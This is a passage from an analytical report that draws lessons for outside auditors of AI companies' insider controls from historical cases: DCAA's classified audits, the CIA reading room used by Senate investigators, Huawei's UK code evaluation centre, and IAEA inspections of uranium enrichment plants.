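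Bales rejected the charge that DCAA had neglected secret work. To advise on a secret contract, she said, auditors also had to check the company's unclassified costs, and it could be efficient for a cleared auditor to do the whole job. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why some people had gone three years without a classified assignment. She also refused to give a group of managers access to the programs for planning, because the special access office and the National Reconnaissance Office had told DCAA to limit how many people had access. The inspectors replied that a small group would not break that instruction. They were probably right, since managers can't plan audits of programs they aren't allowed to know about, but each extra person with access adds some risk.

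The security director of the special access office complained that in more than four years DCAA had never given him a clear answer about what secret information each type of audit required. An AI company could reasonably insist on that answer before letting auditors in. The director had also told the auditors to work in rooms that the programs already used, and to stop taking special access material to unapproved offices. In an AI audit, this would mean leaving the evidence on the company's premises, which avoids the problem of the auditor's safe but makes the auditor more dependent on the company.

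### The end of the Detachment

The Detachment ceased to exist as a separate unit on 1 October 2025. DCAA's *Introducing the Land, Sea and Air Directorates* (2025), a notice published that July, had assigned its field offices to three new directorates, which match the military's main buying commands. The offices were to continue auditing classified work. Fix (2025), a former DCAA manager who now advises contractors, wrote in *DCAA Says Good-Bye to Its Field Detachment* that headquarters would manage a small number of the Detachment's projects for the time being, and that DCAA had not formally announced the unit's elimination. *Reorganized and Refocused* (Calabrese, 2026), another adviser's account, based on a webinar with a DCAA representative, also dates the reorganisation to 1 October.

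DCAA presented the change as a way to cut costs and work more closely with the military's buyers, and did not mention the 2017 findings. Its director, Jennifer Desautel, had run the unit from April 2021 until March 2022, according to her biography on DCAA's website.

The merger might help with planning, since the same managers now oversee a contractor's secret and unclassified work. It might also worsen DCAA's old problem of favouring unclassified audits, because secret audits are moving into directorates that mostly do unclassified ones. Fix expects some change of culture as they move.

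In April 2026 DCAA also announced that it would replace about 180 offices with 23 hubs while keeping offices at key contractor sites. *Here We Go Again, DCAA Reorganization Phase 3*, from Redstone GCI, the consultancy where Fix works, warns that contractors may see their auditors change more often and more audits done by email or video. Auditors can't examine a special access program by email, so audits of secret work will still depend on cleared people close to the sites.

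### Whether private firms may do this work

An AI company's auditor would probably come from a private firm, but the public rules don't make clear whether private accountants may audit classified contracts. Since 2019, private firms have done some of DCAA's audits of past costs under a law meant to reduce the backlog. The conditions that GAO lists neither require a security clearance nor exclude classified contracts. A firm with a sponsor could in principle get a facility clearance. But in 2017, Pentagon policy gave the Detachment responsibility for all of DCAA's audits of special access programs, which suggests that private firms were not expected to do them.

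The conditions that private accountants must meet to audit ordinary contracts would suit an AI audit fairly well. The accountants must have no conflict of interest and must sign non-disclosure agreements. They may use a contractor's private data only for the audit, not to compete for other work, and their working papers become the Pentagon's property. From fiscal 2020 to 2023, private firms completed 485 of the Defense Contract Audit Agency's 2,408 audits of past costs, generally the simpler ones. Despite these conditions, accountants and Pentagon officials told GAO that some contractors were reluctant to give private firms their data.

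*Evaluation of Incurred Cost Audits Performed by Non‑Federal Auditors* (DoD OIG, 2025) examined 16 of the private firms' audits and found that 11 broke government auditing standards. In eight, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to fully support their conclusions. DoD OIG chose audits that covered large sums and questioned few of the costs, so the failure rate across all the firms' audits may be lower. DCAA disagreed with the findings and said that the audits were low-risk.

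DCAA's own reviewers had rated the audits much more favorably. They scored the 57 private audits in GAO's sample against checklists of at least 91 requirements, which covered grammar and arithmetic as well as the expected parts of an audit, and no audit scored below 96%.

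## The CIA reading room used by Senate investigators, 2009 to 2014

The defense auditors stored secret papers carelessly, which is an argument for leaving such papers with their owner. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the US spy agencies, agreed to this arrangement when it investigated the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. From 2009, its staff read the CIA's records in a building the CIA leased, on computers the CIA ran. The CIA decided which records to provide, later removed some of them, and recorded what the staff did in the reading room.

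The Senate investigators were in a stronger position than most AI auditors would be. The 15 staff members assigned to the work had top-secret clearances, according to VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate*, which draws on more than 300 pages of released CIA documents. They worked for a committee that could subpoena the CIA.

### The agreement

In December 2007 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some of its first interrogations. The CIA offered the Senate Intelligence Committee its written records instead, and two committee staff members spent months reading them. In *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, Feinstein (2014), the committee's chair, told the Senate that they had found the interrogations far harsher than the CIA had admitted. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

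The committee wanted the CIA to send the documents to the committee's secure offices, as agencies had done in earlier investigations. CIA director Leon Panetta offered a reading room in northern Virginia instead. He had good reason to be careful, because the committee was demanding unredacted papers that named CIA officers and informants and gave the locations of secret prisons.

The two sides set out terms in letters of 2 and 4 June 2009. The committee would have a "walled-off" drive for its own work. The only CIA employees with access to it would be computer staff, who could not share what they saw there without the committee's permission. Panetta added that other CIA employees would need access to the rest of the network to load documents and check material leaving the room. Nobody signed a final agreement, and the letters did not specify what the CIA could do if it suspected a security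 breach.

The CIA never built the separate network. It put everything in one system and used permissions to control who could open what, because this made documents easier to share, according to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015). The CIA's computer staff could see the whole system, and its security monitoring recorded nearly everything the Senate staff did. At each login, the Senate staff had to click past a warning that they had no expectation of privacy.

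An AI company could easily do the same by giving its auditors a private folder instead of a private network. The auditors would not notice the difference in daily use, so they should have their own technician test the separation before they write anything down.

### What went into the room

Contractors hired by the CIA read each document several times before the committee's staff saw it. They were looking for papers that were unrelated to the investigation or that the president might withhold under executive privilege, his claimed right to keep some internal advice from Congress. The CIA supplied more than 6.2 million pages this way. Feinstein complained that the screening was slow and very expensive, and that it gave the contractors access to sensitive material they would not otherwise have seen.

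The pages came without an index or any order, and Feinstein called them a "document dump". The staff asked the CIA for a search tool and printed or copied important files so they could find them again.

The investigators could not use a search tool to find out what the contractors had held back. They needed a list of every document the CIA had collected, showing which ones it withheld and why, and a neutral reviewer to check a sample of the withheld documents. An auditor of insider misuse would need such a list even more. Without one, if the logs she receives have no entries for a weekend, she cannot tell whether nobody used the model or somebody removed the entries.

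### The documents that disappeared

In May 2010 the staff noticed that they could no longer open some documents they had already received. Feinstein said that CIA personnel first denied removing anything, then blamed the computer contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. She eventually learned that roughly 870 documents or pages had been removed in February 2010 and about 50 more in mid-May. The CIA board counted 926 documents, close to Feinstein's total, but placed the removal in May.

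According to the board, the CIA had mixed these documents with others by mistake before anyone screened them for privilege. The White House then reviewed them, and the CIA returned most and kept the ones it considered privileged. The CIA's head of congressional affairs apologised, and the White House agreed that no more documents should be removed without notice.

The explanation is plausible, since anyone handing over millions of pages will make mistakes. But the CIA corrected its mistake secretly, and the staff found out only because they knew the documents well. A neutral custodian, such as a court officer, could have kept a sealed copy of everything the CIA supplied. The CIA could still have asked for a document back, but the custodian would have told the committee, and someone other than the CIA would have decided whether to return it. A list of digital fingerprints, held by both sides,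 would at least have exposed any removal or alteration.

### The Panetta Review

While the Senate staff read, CIA employees in the same building were summarising the same records for Panetta. These summaries became known as the Panetta Review, and Feinstein said they acknowledged significant CIA wrongdoing. The CIA regarded them as privileged and had not meant to share them.

VICE News reports that Daniel Jones, the main author of the Senate's study, came across them on 9 November 2010 while using the search tool. Because of a fault, the tool did not enforce the permissions meant to keep each side out of the other's files from its installation in November 2009 until April 2013.

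The two sides disagreed about how the summaries had reached the committee. Feinstein said that the staff had found them among the documents supplied, and that she could not tell whether the CIA had provided them deliberately or by accident, or whether a whistleblower had. John Brennan, by then the CIA's director, replied in a January 2014 letter, which the CIA (2023) released under the Freedom of Information Act. He wrote that the CIA's log of supplied material did not list the summaries, and that someone might have exploited a weakness in the network. A CIA security team concluded that someone had gone straight to the folder and copied the files, but one member of the team did not know how that person had found the folder.

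The CIA's faulty tool probably explains most of this, because it led the staff to summaries the CIA had not released. In November 2012 a Senate staff member told the CIA that the tool was indexing the committee's private work and asked the agency to stop this, according to emptywheel (2015), a national security blog that quotes the CIA's Inspector General. People knowingly exploiting a flaw would be unlikely to draw attention to it, although the warning came two years after Jones's discovery.

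Two separate networks would have prevented the whole episode, because a search tool on the committee's network could not have reached the CIA's files. By not separating them, the CIA exposed the committee's work and also papers that it badly wanted to keep private. It is therefore in an AI company's own interest to put auditors on a separate network.

Most of the summaries disappeared from the committee's side, probably in 2010, but the staff still had copies. In June 2013 the CIA formally disputed parts of the Senate's study, including points that Feinstein said the CIA had conceded in its own summaries. The staff then carried a printed portion of the summaries to the committee's safe in the Senate.

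Under the 2009 letters, the CIA was supposed to check documents before they left the building. The Senate staff bypassed that check and blacked out the sensitive names and prison locations themselves. Feinstein defended them, saying the CIA had already destroyed tapes and removed documents. Her reason was serious, but an AI company could fairly point out that cleared readers took a secret document out of a reading room without its owner's knowledge.

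The board also described two smaller lapses. One staff member, who later left the committee's team over misuse of the network, had reported having a camera in the secure building, and another had tried to get around a limit on printing. The public text of the CIA's reports describes no case of the staff leaking a secret to the public, though neither investigation was supposed to examine the staff's conduct. A neutral custodian would also have helped here, because the staff could have given that person the disputed pages instead of taking them away.

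### The search of the committee's drive

In November 2013 Feinstein asked Brennan for the complete Panetta Review, and in early January 2014 the CIA refused. By then a CIA lawyer suspected that the committee already had some of it. From about 9 January, CIA computer staff used their administrator access to search the committee's drive and found the files. CIA lawyers also had the agency's monitoring team examine its stored records to learn whether Senate staff had opened or printed the files.

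Brennan ordered a halt on 14 January. The next day he told Feinstein and the committee's vice chairman, Saxby Chambliss, about the search and proposed a joint investigation, which the committee declined. The CIA's Office of Security went ahead alone. It searched the emails of the committee's Democratic majority staff by keyword and read some of them.

The public first got a mild account of this. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014), prepared for Congress, says that the Office of Security had not known of Brennan's order. The full version, *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), adds that the Office of Security knew the committee had declined a joint review, asked Brennan's staff to approve a review by the CIA alone, and did not wait for an answer.

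In February 2014 the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible computer crimes. He had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation program, and Feinstein said the study named him more than 1,600 times. She called his report a potential effort to intimidate her staff. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. A Senate aide told reporters, in a story carried by PBS, that the CIA employees escaped charges partly because the computers sat on a network the CIA was entitled to monitor.

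Brennan then appointed the accountability board, chaired by Evan Bayh, a former senator who had served on the committee. Its other members included CIA officials. The board rejected most of the Inspector General's findings.

| Issue | Inspector General, July 2014 | Accountability board, after deliberations ending in November 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2009 letters | They created a common understanding that only computer staff could enter the committee's drive, to run the network | They left no clear agreement about suspected security breaches |
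| The two lawyers and three computer staff | They improperly accessed the drive or caused others to | They acted reasonably and deserved no discipline |
| The staff's emails | The Office of Security searched all of the majority staff's emails and read some | The CIA wrongly read five emails, none of them substantive, because of poor communication |
| The computer staff's candour | They withheld what they had done in their first interviews | The Inspector General's interview records were too thin to support this |
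| The report to the Justice Department | It had no factual basis | The security team's work supplied a basis |

On access, the Inspector General had a better case than the board. The board had some good arguments. The CIA had a legal duty to protect the material, and Senate staff had sometimes asked CIA technicians to look for missing documents on the committee's side. But helping a reader find a file is very different from secretly checking what she has read, and the committee's letter of 2 June was fairly plain about who could enter the drive. VICE News also obtained an apology that Brennan drafted in July 2014, in which he accepted that the search had broken the 2009 understanding. He never sent it and apologised in person instead.

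Reid, the Senate majority leader, ordered a separate forensic examination by the Senate's security chief, but VICE News reported in 2015 that nobody had revealed the findings. The CIA also held the physical evidence. In April 2014, CIA staff learned that someone had replaced the search tool while they were under orders to preserve evidence. The CIA called this a routine update and said it had kept the data.

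The board recommended that any future shared network be covered by a signed agreement on ownership, monitoring and suspected breaches, and that no single officer hold both operational control and oversight. Those rules would make it easier to assign blame afterwards. To prevent the search, the committee would have needed its own computers, an administrator who answered to it, and encryption keys that the CIA did not hold. An outside security team could have watched for leaks and alerted both sides at once.

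This protection matters more in an audit of insider misuse, because an auditor's searches of one executive's logs, or her notes on a company computer, would reveal whom she suspects. If the AI company provides the room and the computers, as OpenAI has for court experts in copyright cases, it could warn the executive the same day.

### The report and how much of it came out

The investigation still produced a very critical report, which the committee approved in December 2012 by nine votes to six. Feinstein said in March 2014, while the staff were still revising it, that it was 6,300 pages long, and VICE News gives 6,700 for the finished version. The committee concluded that the CIA's harsh interrogation methods had not been effective. The CIA disputed important parts of the report, and the committee's Republicans, who had withdrawn from the investigation in 2009, wrote a dissent.

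The staff had years to work and a huge number of original records, so the CIA would have found it hard to hide the main facts by removing a few hundred documents. They also had a chair who could take their complaints to the White House and the Senate floor. A private auditor with a three-month contract would lack these advantages, and all the evidence could be in a few missing log entries.

The CIA also influenced what was published. The committee had promised not to release any material until the CIA or the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the spy agencies, declared it unclassified. The White House put the CIA in charge of redacting the executive summary, and the committee and the CIA argued for months, partly over the false names the committee had used for CIA officers. An independent reviewer could have judged whether each deletion protected a secret or only spared the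 CIA embarrassment.

The committee published the summary on 9 December 2014, according to a Justice Department email about the release. The summary was 525 pages long, about 8% of the length of the full report. According to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': CIA Admits 'Mistakenly' Deleting Copy of Senate Torture Report* (2016), the full report was still secret in May 2016, and the CIA had mistakenly deleted one of its own copies.

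## The British centre where cleared staff examined Huawei's source code

The CIA owned the room and the computers that Senate staff used to investigate it. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei owned its inspection centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and also paid for the work and employed the inspectors. The British government vetted the inspectors, and from 2015 to 2021 a board chaired by a government official published an annual report on the results. The later reports contained severe criticism of Huawei's engineering but almost none of its source code, the readable text from which software is made.

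This case is closer than the previous three to an audit of an AI company, because the secrets belonged to a private firm with competitors.

### Why Britain wanted the centre

In 2005 BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, signed a contract with Huawei for equipment in a £10 billion upgrade. Officials did not raise the security risks with ministers until 2006, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentary committee that oversees Britain's spy agencies. In 2008 the Security Service warned that China could in theory use weaknesses in Huawei's equipment to get into BT's network. It would not matter much whether Huawei had planted a weakness or a careless programmer had left it there.

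Other operators were also buying from Huawei, and in 2010 the government suggested an evaluation centre. Huawei agreed to fund it and opened it that November. The company denied direct links with the Chinese state and promised that the centre would be "like a glasshouse". The committee pointed out that Huawei also had a commercial motive, because a good record in Britain might reassure other governments. The United States and Australia were growing more suspicious of the company.

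GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, dealt with Huawei for the government, later through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

### Who employed and checked the inspectors

In January 2013 the centre had 22 staff, all British nationals. Its director had been a senior GCHQ official and controlled the budget and hiring. The Intelligence and Security Committee still called this a "self-policing arrangement" and wanted GCHQ to employ the staff. GCHQ replied that Huawei employees could use internal systems that the company almost never opened to outsiders, such as its database of known defects.

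The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review the government promised in reply, sided with GCHQ. Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder for outsiders to access its products. The same difficulty could arise at an AI company whose systems contain a supplier's secrets. As a compromise, the review recommended that GCHQ lead senior appointments, an oversight board supervise the centre, and vetted auditors check its independence every year.

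All permanent staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold. Vetting typically took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. Three recruits failed and had to leave in 2017, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, and another failed the next year. Few people had the technical skills and could pass the vetting, so the centre stayed small, with 38 staff at the end of 2018. AI auditors with clearance would probably be just as hard to find.

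The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from Huawei's British arm, government departments, BT and Vodafone. The board tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed. In practice all the members, including Huawei's executives, approved the annual reports and the criticism in them.

Cleared staff from the accounting firm Ernst & Young carried out the yearly audit, at the government's expense. They checked whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre through its budget, hiring, purchasing, choice of products to test, or reports. They also checked whether Huawei delivered code and equipment on time. Every year they reported no major concerns.

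They did find smaller problems. In 2019 Huawei was late with 5 of 30 hardware requests and 3 of 27 software requests, and one of the delays held up an evaluation. In December 2020 Huawei's letter delegating authority to the centre's managing director expired before the company had issued a new one, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei later fixed this, but the lapse shows that the centre's independence depended partly on a document the company had to renew.

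The audit also had large gaps. The board agreed that Ernst & Young would not assess the quality of the technical work, whether the overall arrangement made sense, or who could get into the building and its computers.

### What the staff examined

In a product evaluation, staff analysed one piece of Huawei equipment by itself, with the help of tools that scanned its software. In a solution evaluation, they tested products in the context of a particular operator's network. The NCSC, the operators and the centre set priorities together, and the NCSC wanted every relevant product evaluated at least once every two years.

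In 2018 the centre moved to a new building with room for copies of several operators' networks. British security officials judged it secure enough for the work, and Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all of the company's source code, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. AI companies and their auditors could likewise require approval from both sides, since each has different secrets to protect. But the core work could only be done inside the building, and during the pandemic product evaluations fell from 42 in 2019 to 24 in 2020.

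The NCSC also sent its own experts to Huawei's offices in China. In Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei showed them its process for managing software components and some evidence that its engineers followed it. The NCSC then chose a component, the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, and had Huawei's engineers search the live development database for it. The search returned an unmanageable number of permitted versions, including unsupported ones with known flaws.

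An auditor of an AI company's insider controls could work the same way. She could name an account and a date and watch an engineer search the logs, instead of accepting a prepared extract.

### Matching the code to the equipment

Inspectors prefer to read source code because people can follow it, but the equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code. So inspectors also have to show that the installed binary came from the source code they read.

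Suppose the source code for a router includes a rule that locks out anyone who enters three wrong passwords. The inspectors read the code, find nothing wrong and approve it. But the company built the binary on the routers in use from a different version, with an extra line that lets in anyone who types a certain phrase. The inspectors were right about the code they read, but their approval doesn't show that the routers in use are secure.

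The inspectors can catch this by compiling the approved code themselves and comparing the result with the installed binary. If the two match, the inspectors read the right version. If they differ, someone has to explain every difference, because the cause might be the extra line or something harmless. Some compilers, for example, put the date into the file, so the same code compiled on Monday and on Tuesday produces two different binaries.

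Engineers call a successful match binary equivalence. The centre first tried to show it in 2011 and could not, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code. The delivery team had extracted just the code for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to send the full code, and by December 2017 it had replaced every package with one that contained more code.

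So for about seven years, cleared experts in a secure building were studying incomplete code. There is no evidence that Huawei used the missing parts to hide anything, and its explanation is believable, but the staff could not have known what was in them. Vetting and locked doors control what leaves the room, so they could not ensure that Huawei supplied all the code.

Even with the full code, Huawei's way of building software made it very hard to match the code to the binaries. Some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same code, and the machines that compiled it often contained leftovers from earlier jobs. By the 2018 report, the centre and Huawei had reliably rebuilt one product, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their systems. In 2019 the centre verified eight builds. The NCSC still had little faith that this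 would last, because Huawei treated matching as a special project for Britain when it should have been a routine result of making the software.

A match shows only that the inspectors read the right code, which could still contain many security flaws.

An AI auditor would meet this problem when confirming which model the hardware is running and when checking the controls on insiders. A settings file might require two people to approve any change to a model, while the system in use accepts one approval. The auditor could discover this by trying to make a change with only one approval, but not by reading the file in a secure room.

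### "Limited assurance"

The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its first report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". The press took this as approval of Huawei's equipment, as in The Register's *Huawei networking kit gets the green light from Blighty's spooks* (2015). The board repeated its conclusion in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) and *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017).

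These conclusions now look too confident. Nobody had yet shown that the code examined in Banbury was the same as the code running in the networks, and by 2017 the board itself had reported the partial deliveries of code and the failure to match the two.

In July 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board changed its verdict, saying it could now give "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated. One reason was that the source code had not been shown to match the installed software. Another was that Huawei's products relied on other companies' software, some of it critical to security. Long-term support for that software would end in 2020, but many of the products would stay in use for longer.

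The phrase meant that the board could vouch only in part for Britain's ability to manage the risks of Huawei's equipment over the long term. It did not mean that British networks had become less safe that year. The board could give even this partial assurance only because the centre had given officials and operators a fairly good understanding of the defects.

The March 2019 report was harsher. The board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security, and no material progress since the year before. In 2018 the centre had told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many were serious and basic, such as default passwords and weak encryption.

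The board supported this with figures from two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four releases, and 304 partial copies. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to find and repair every affected copy. Huawei had cut the complete copies to six in the newer version, but that version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

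The centre also counted how often the base station's software used unsafe functions for handling memory. A safe function checks that incoming data fits into the space set aside for it. An unsafe one does not, so an attacker may be able to send too much data and overwrite whatever comes next. Huawei's own coding rules required the safe versions. The HCSEC Oversight Board gave these counts for a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources:

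| What the function does | Uses of safe versions | Uses of unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies blocks of memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
| Copies text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| Formats text | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

In some places, programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so anyone skimming the source code would have thought the programmers had followed the rules. The board suggested that some developers might be deliberately hiding poor code instead of correcting it. The false names did not affect the centre's counts, which came from the binary. An AI company's staff could similarly label an account "read-only" when it can alter a model, so an auditor should test what accounts can do.

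The NCSC did not believe that the defects were the result of interference by the Chinese state.

### What the board published and what it kept back

The 2019 report was the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's products by any national government up to then, according to the law firm Skadden's note *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). But the only code it included was two one-line examples of the misleading names. The board named the product, described the kinds of flaw and gave the counts. The centre sent the details of each vulnerability to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei.

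A rival could not have rebuilt a base station from the report. An attacker would have learned that the software was badly written, and perhaps that old OpenSSL flaws were worth trying, but not where most of the vulnerabilities were.

Under the board's rules, members could not disclose confidential information without its owner's written consent, though the board could still produce its annual report. The board agreed to consider any claim by Huawei that a matter was commercially sensitive, as long as it could still report properly on the risks to Britain. It said it had not needed a secret annex. Huawei could argue for leaving something out, but GCHQ made the final decision. In the Senate's investigation, by contrast, the CIA had a large say in what the public could read about it.

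A report on an AI company's insider controls could follow this example. The auditors might publish how many people could alter a model without a second approval, or the share of computing time missing from the logs, but not name the accounts or describe the monitoring. The public would learn much more from these figures than from a pass or a fail.

The board's reports do not seem to mention any leak of Huawei's code through the centre. This is moderately good evidence that none happened, because Huawei had seats on the board and would have had strong reason to complain about a leak. But Ernst & Young did not examine access to the building or the computers, and someone who copied code carefully might have left no trace.

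According to the reports, in 2019 the centre mistakenly released three reports to Huawei before the NCSC or the operators had them. All three concerned low-impact flaws, and the centre changed its system to prevent a repeat. The timing can matter a great deal when a flaw is more serious. That same year the centre found one that could affect the whole country, and Huawei had to wait for the full details while British operators protected themselves. An AI auditor who discovered that an executive could bypass the controls would need a similar right to tell the board of directors or a regulator first.

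### Whether Huawei mended the faults

Huawei fixed many of the individual faults but did much less about the working habits that had caused them. In 2016 it rejected the centre's report on Huawei's disorderly build process. Two years later it accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering. The board called this no more than a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified, and noted that similar promises since 2012 had brought no visible improvement. In autumn 2018 the board asked for a plan to repair one product, the 4G base station. After extensions of one week and then four more, Huawei had still not produced a plan that the NCSC found credible.

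In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line equipment, and operators had to take extraordinary measures to protect their networks. Huawei issued a patch on time, but it included a new command that switched off some of the product's protective checks. The HCSEC Oversight Board said this showed "a complete lack of security awareness".

| Report | Product evaluations in the year covered | Matching code to installed software | Board's view of progress |
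|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | One product rebuilt reliably | Disappointing |
| 2019 | 39 | No further product verified | No material progress |
| 2020 | 42 | Eight builds verified | Limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | Eight builds met the standard | Reported faults fixed, but no overall improvement in quality |

During 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported. By the end of the year, Huawei and the operators had also updated or replaced about half of the many circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system, and another 23% had reached the end of their supported life. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this progress remarkable given the pandemic. But the centre kept finding new problems of the same kind.

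Huawei had long attributed suspicion of it to paranoia and discrimination against China. In 2012 it told the US Congress that it would be "immensely foolish" to risk involvement in espionage. The centre's results partly support the company, since the NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering. But a well-hidden back door can look like an ordinary mistake, so the results do not rule one out. GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee in 2008 that nobody could read more than a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything. The committee also doubted that better engineering would protect Britain against deliberate flaws.

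Self-policing turned out to be a less serious problem than it seemed. Huawei paid the centre's staff, but their findings still embarrassed the company around the world, probably because GCHQ controlled their clearances and had a large say in who led them. Huawei did more harm by controlling what it delivered to the centre than by paying the staff.

### The restrictions of 2020

Britain restricted Huawei, but not because the centre had found a back door. In January 2020 the government set out limits on the use of equipment from suppliers it considered high-risk, and made the centre's continued work one of the conditions for using Huawei equipment. In May the United States tightened its export rules, making it harder for Huawei to use American technology. In July the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027, and the NCSC advised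 them to stop buying certain Huawei products.

The NCSC made the decision because it expected the American rules to make it harder to provide enough assurance about some products. Huawei had already begun to replace American components, and the centre expected to need more time and skill to examine the new hardware. The oversight board had no part in the decision. Years of poor findings probably counted against Huawei, but the immediate problem was that its products were about to change faster than the inspectors could examine them. AI companies change their models and internal systems even faster, so an audit of their controls could go out of date within months.

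American sanctions also affected the centre directly. It was part of Huawei's British company, so it had been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, which delayed some purchases of testing tools and equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list. Huawei remained the indirect owner, and Ernst & Young continued its audits.

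That year a contractual matter, which the board did not explain, limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to examine. The board insisted that no contract should do this, and said that Huawei understood its position. In June 2021 the centre was still operating in Banbury. The NCSC considered the centre essential for as long as Huawei's equipment remained in British networks, but expected operators to send it far fewer new products.

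## Nuclear inspections inside uranium enrichment plants

Nuclear inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant must confirm what the plant is making while learning as little as possible about its enrichment machines. The cleared staff in Banbury, by contrast, were supposed to read all of Huawei's source code.

The inspectors work for the Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promise not to make any, and let the IAEA check their nuclear plants.

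Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and bombs need about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the percentage slightly by spinning uranium gas very fast, so plants connect many centrifuges in groups called cascades. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Enriching uranium to 3.5% takes 61% of the work needed to reach 90%, according to *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a set of slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory (Boyer, 2014). A plant licensed only for reactor fuel could quickly make enough material for a bomb by misusing whole cascades, or even their valves and sampling ports, according to Hunt's *Integrated Safeguards Concepts for Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plants*.

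Inspectors therefore want to enter the centrifuge hall, but the owners have good reasons to keep them out. Centrifuge designs are valuable trade secrets. They are also dangerous if they spread, because a centrifuge plant is easier to hide than one using an older enrichment method. It needs less space and about a fiftieth of the electricity. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan was an insider, not an inspector, but his theft shows how much harm one leak can do.

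AI companies have similar reasons to guard their model weights. An auditor checking for insider misuse would also have a narrow question to answer and have to look for the answer among secrets she does not need.

### The agreement of 1983

*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), a history based on released American, British and German files, says governments argued for more than a decade about letting inspectors into sensitive areas. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors were refused entry to the Dutch plant at Almelo. He says they could stay outside, but from there they couldn't assure anyone that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

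In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. The six were the United States, Japan, Australia and the three countries that jointly ran the enrichment company Urenco: Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The Urenco countries struggled to agree even among themselves. By late 1981, Walker writes, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal for Almelo.

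West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the United States about whether inspections should look for undeclared material. The negotiators never settled that, but they agreed on technical measures. After two and a half years, they chose "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the halls, in addition to material accounting outside them (Menzel, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*).

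By December 1984 the scheme's British participants had opened their commercial centrifuge plants at Capenhurst to the IAEA, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1984). Britain already had nuclear weapons, and its agreement with the IAEA allowed it more secrecy. Another answer, in Hansard (1985), confirms that routine inspections excluded certain areas of some British facilities for national security reasons.

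### Counting the uranium

Most of the inspectors' work takes place outside the hall and resembles stocktaking. Uranium arrives in large steel cylinders, goes through the centrifuges as a gas, and leaves in other cylinders as enriched product or depleted waste. To check the operator's records, inspectors weigh a random sample of cylinders, measure the enrichment through the steel with radiation detectors, and send some uranium to the IAEA's laboratory. They also put seals on cylinders they have checked, so that nobody can swap the contents unnoticed.

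*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes either monthly inspections on a fixed schedule or three to six a year at short notice. Inspectors also do a full stocktaking each year, which can take ten of them five working days. Temporary cameras may monitor cylinders moving in and out of the process, but operators or governments typically forbid cameras in the hall.

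At the end of the year the inspectors work out how much uranium is missing:

*Unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

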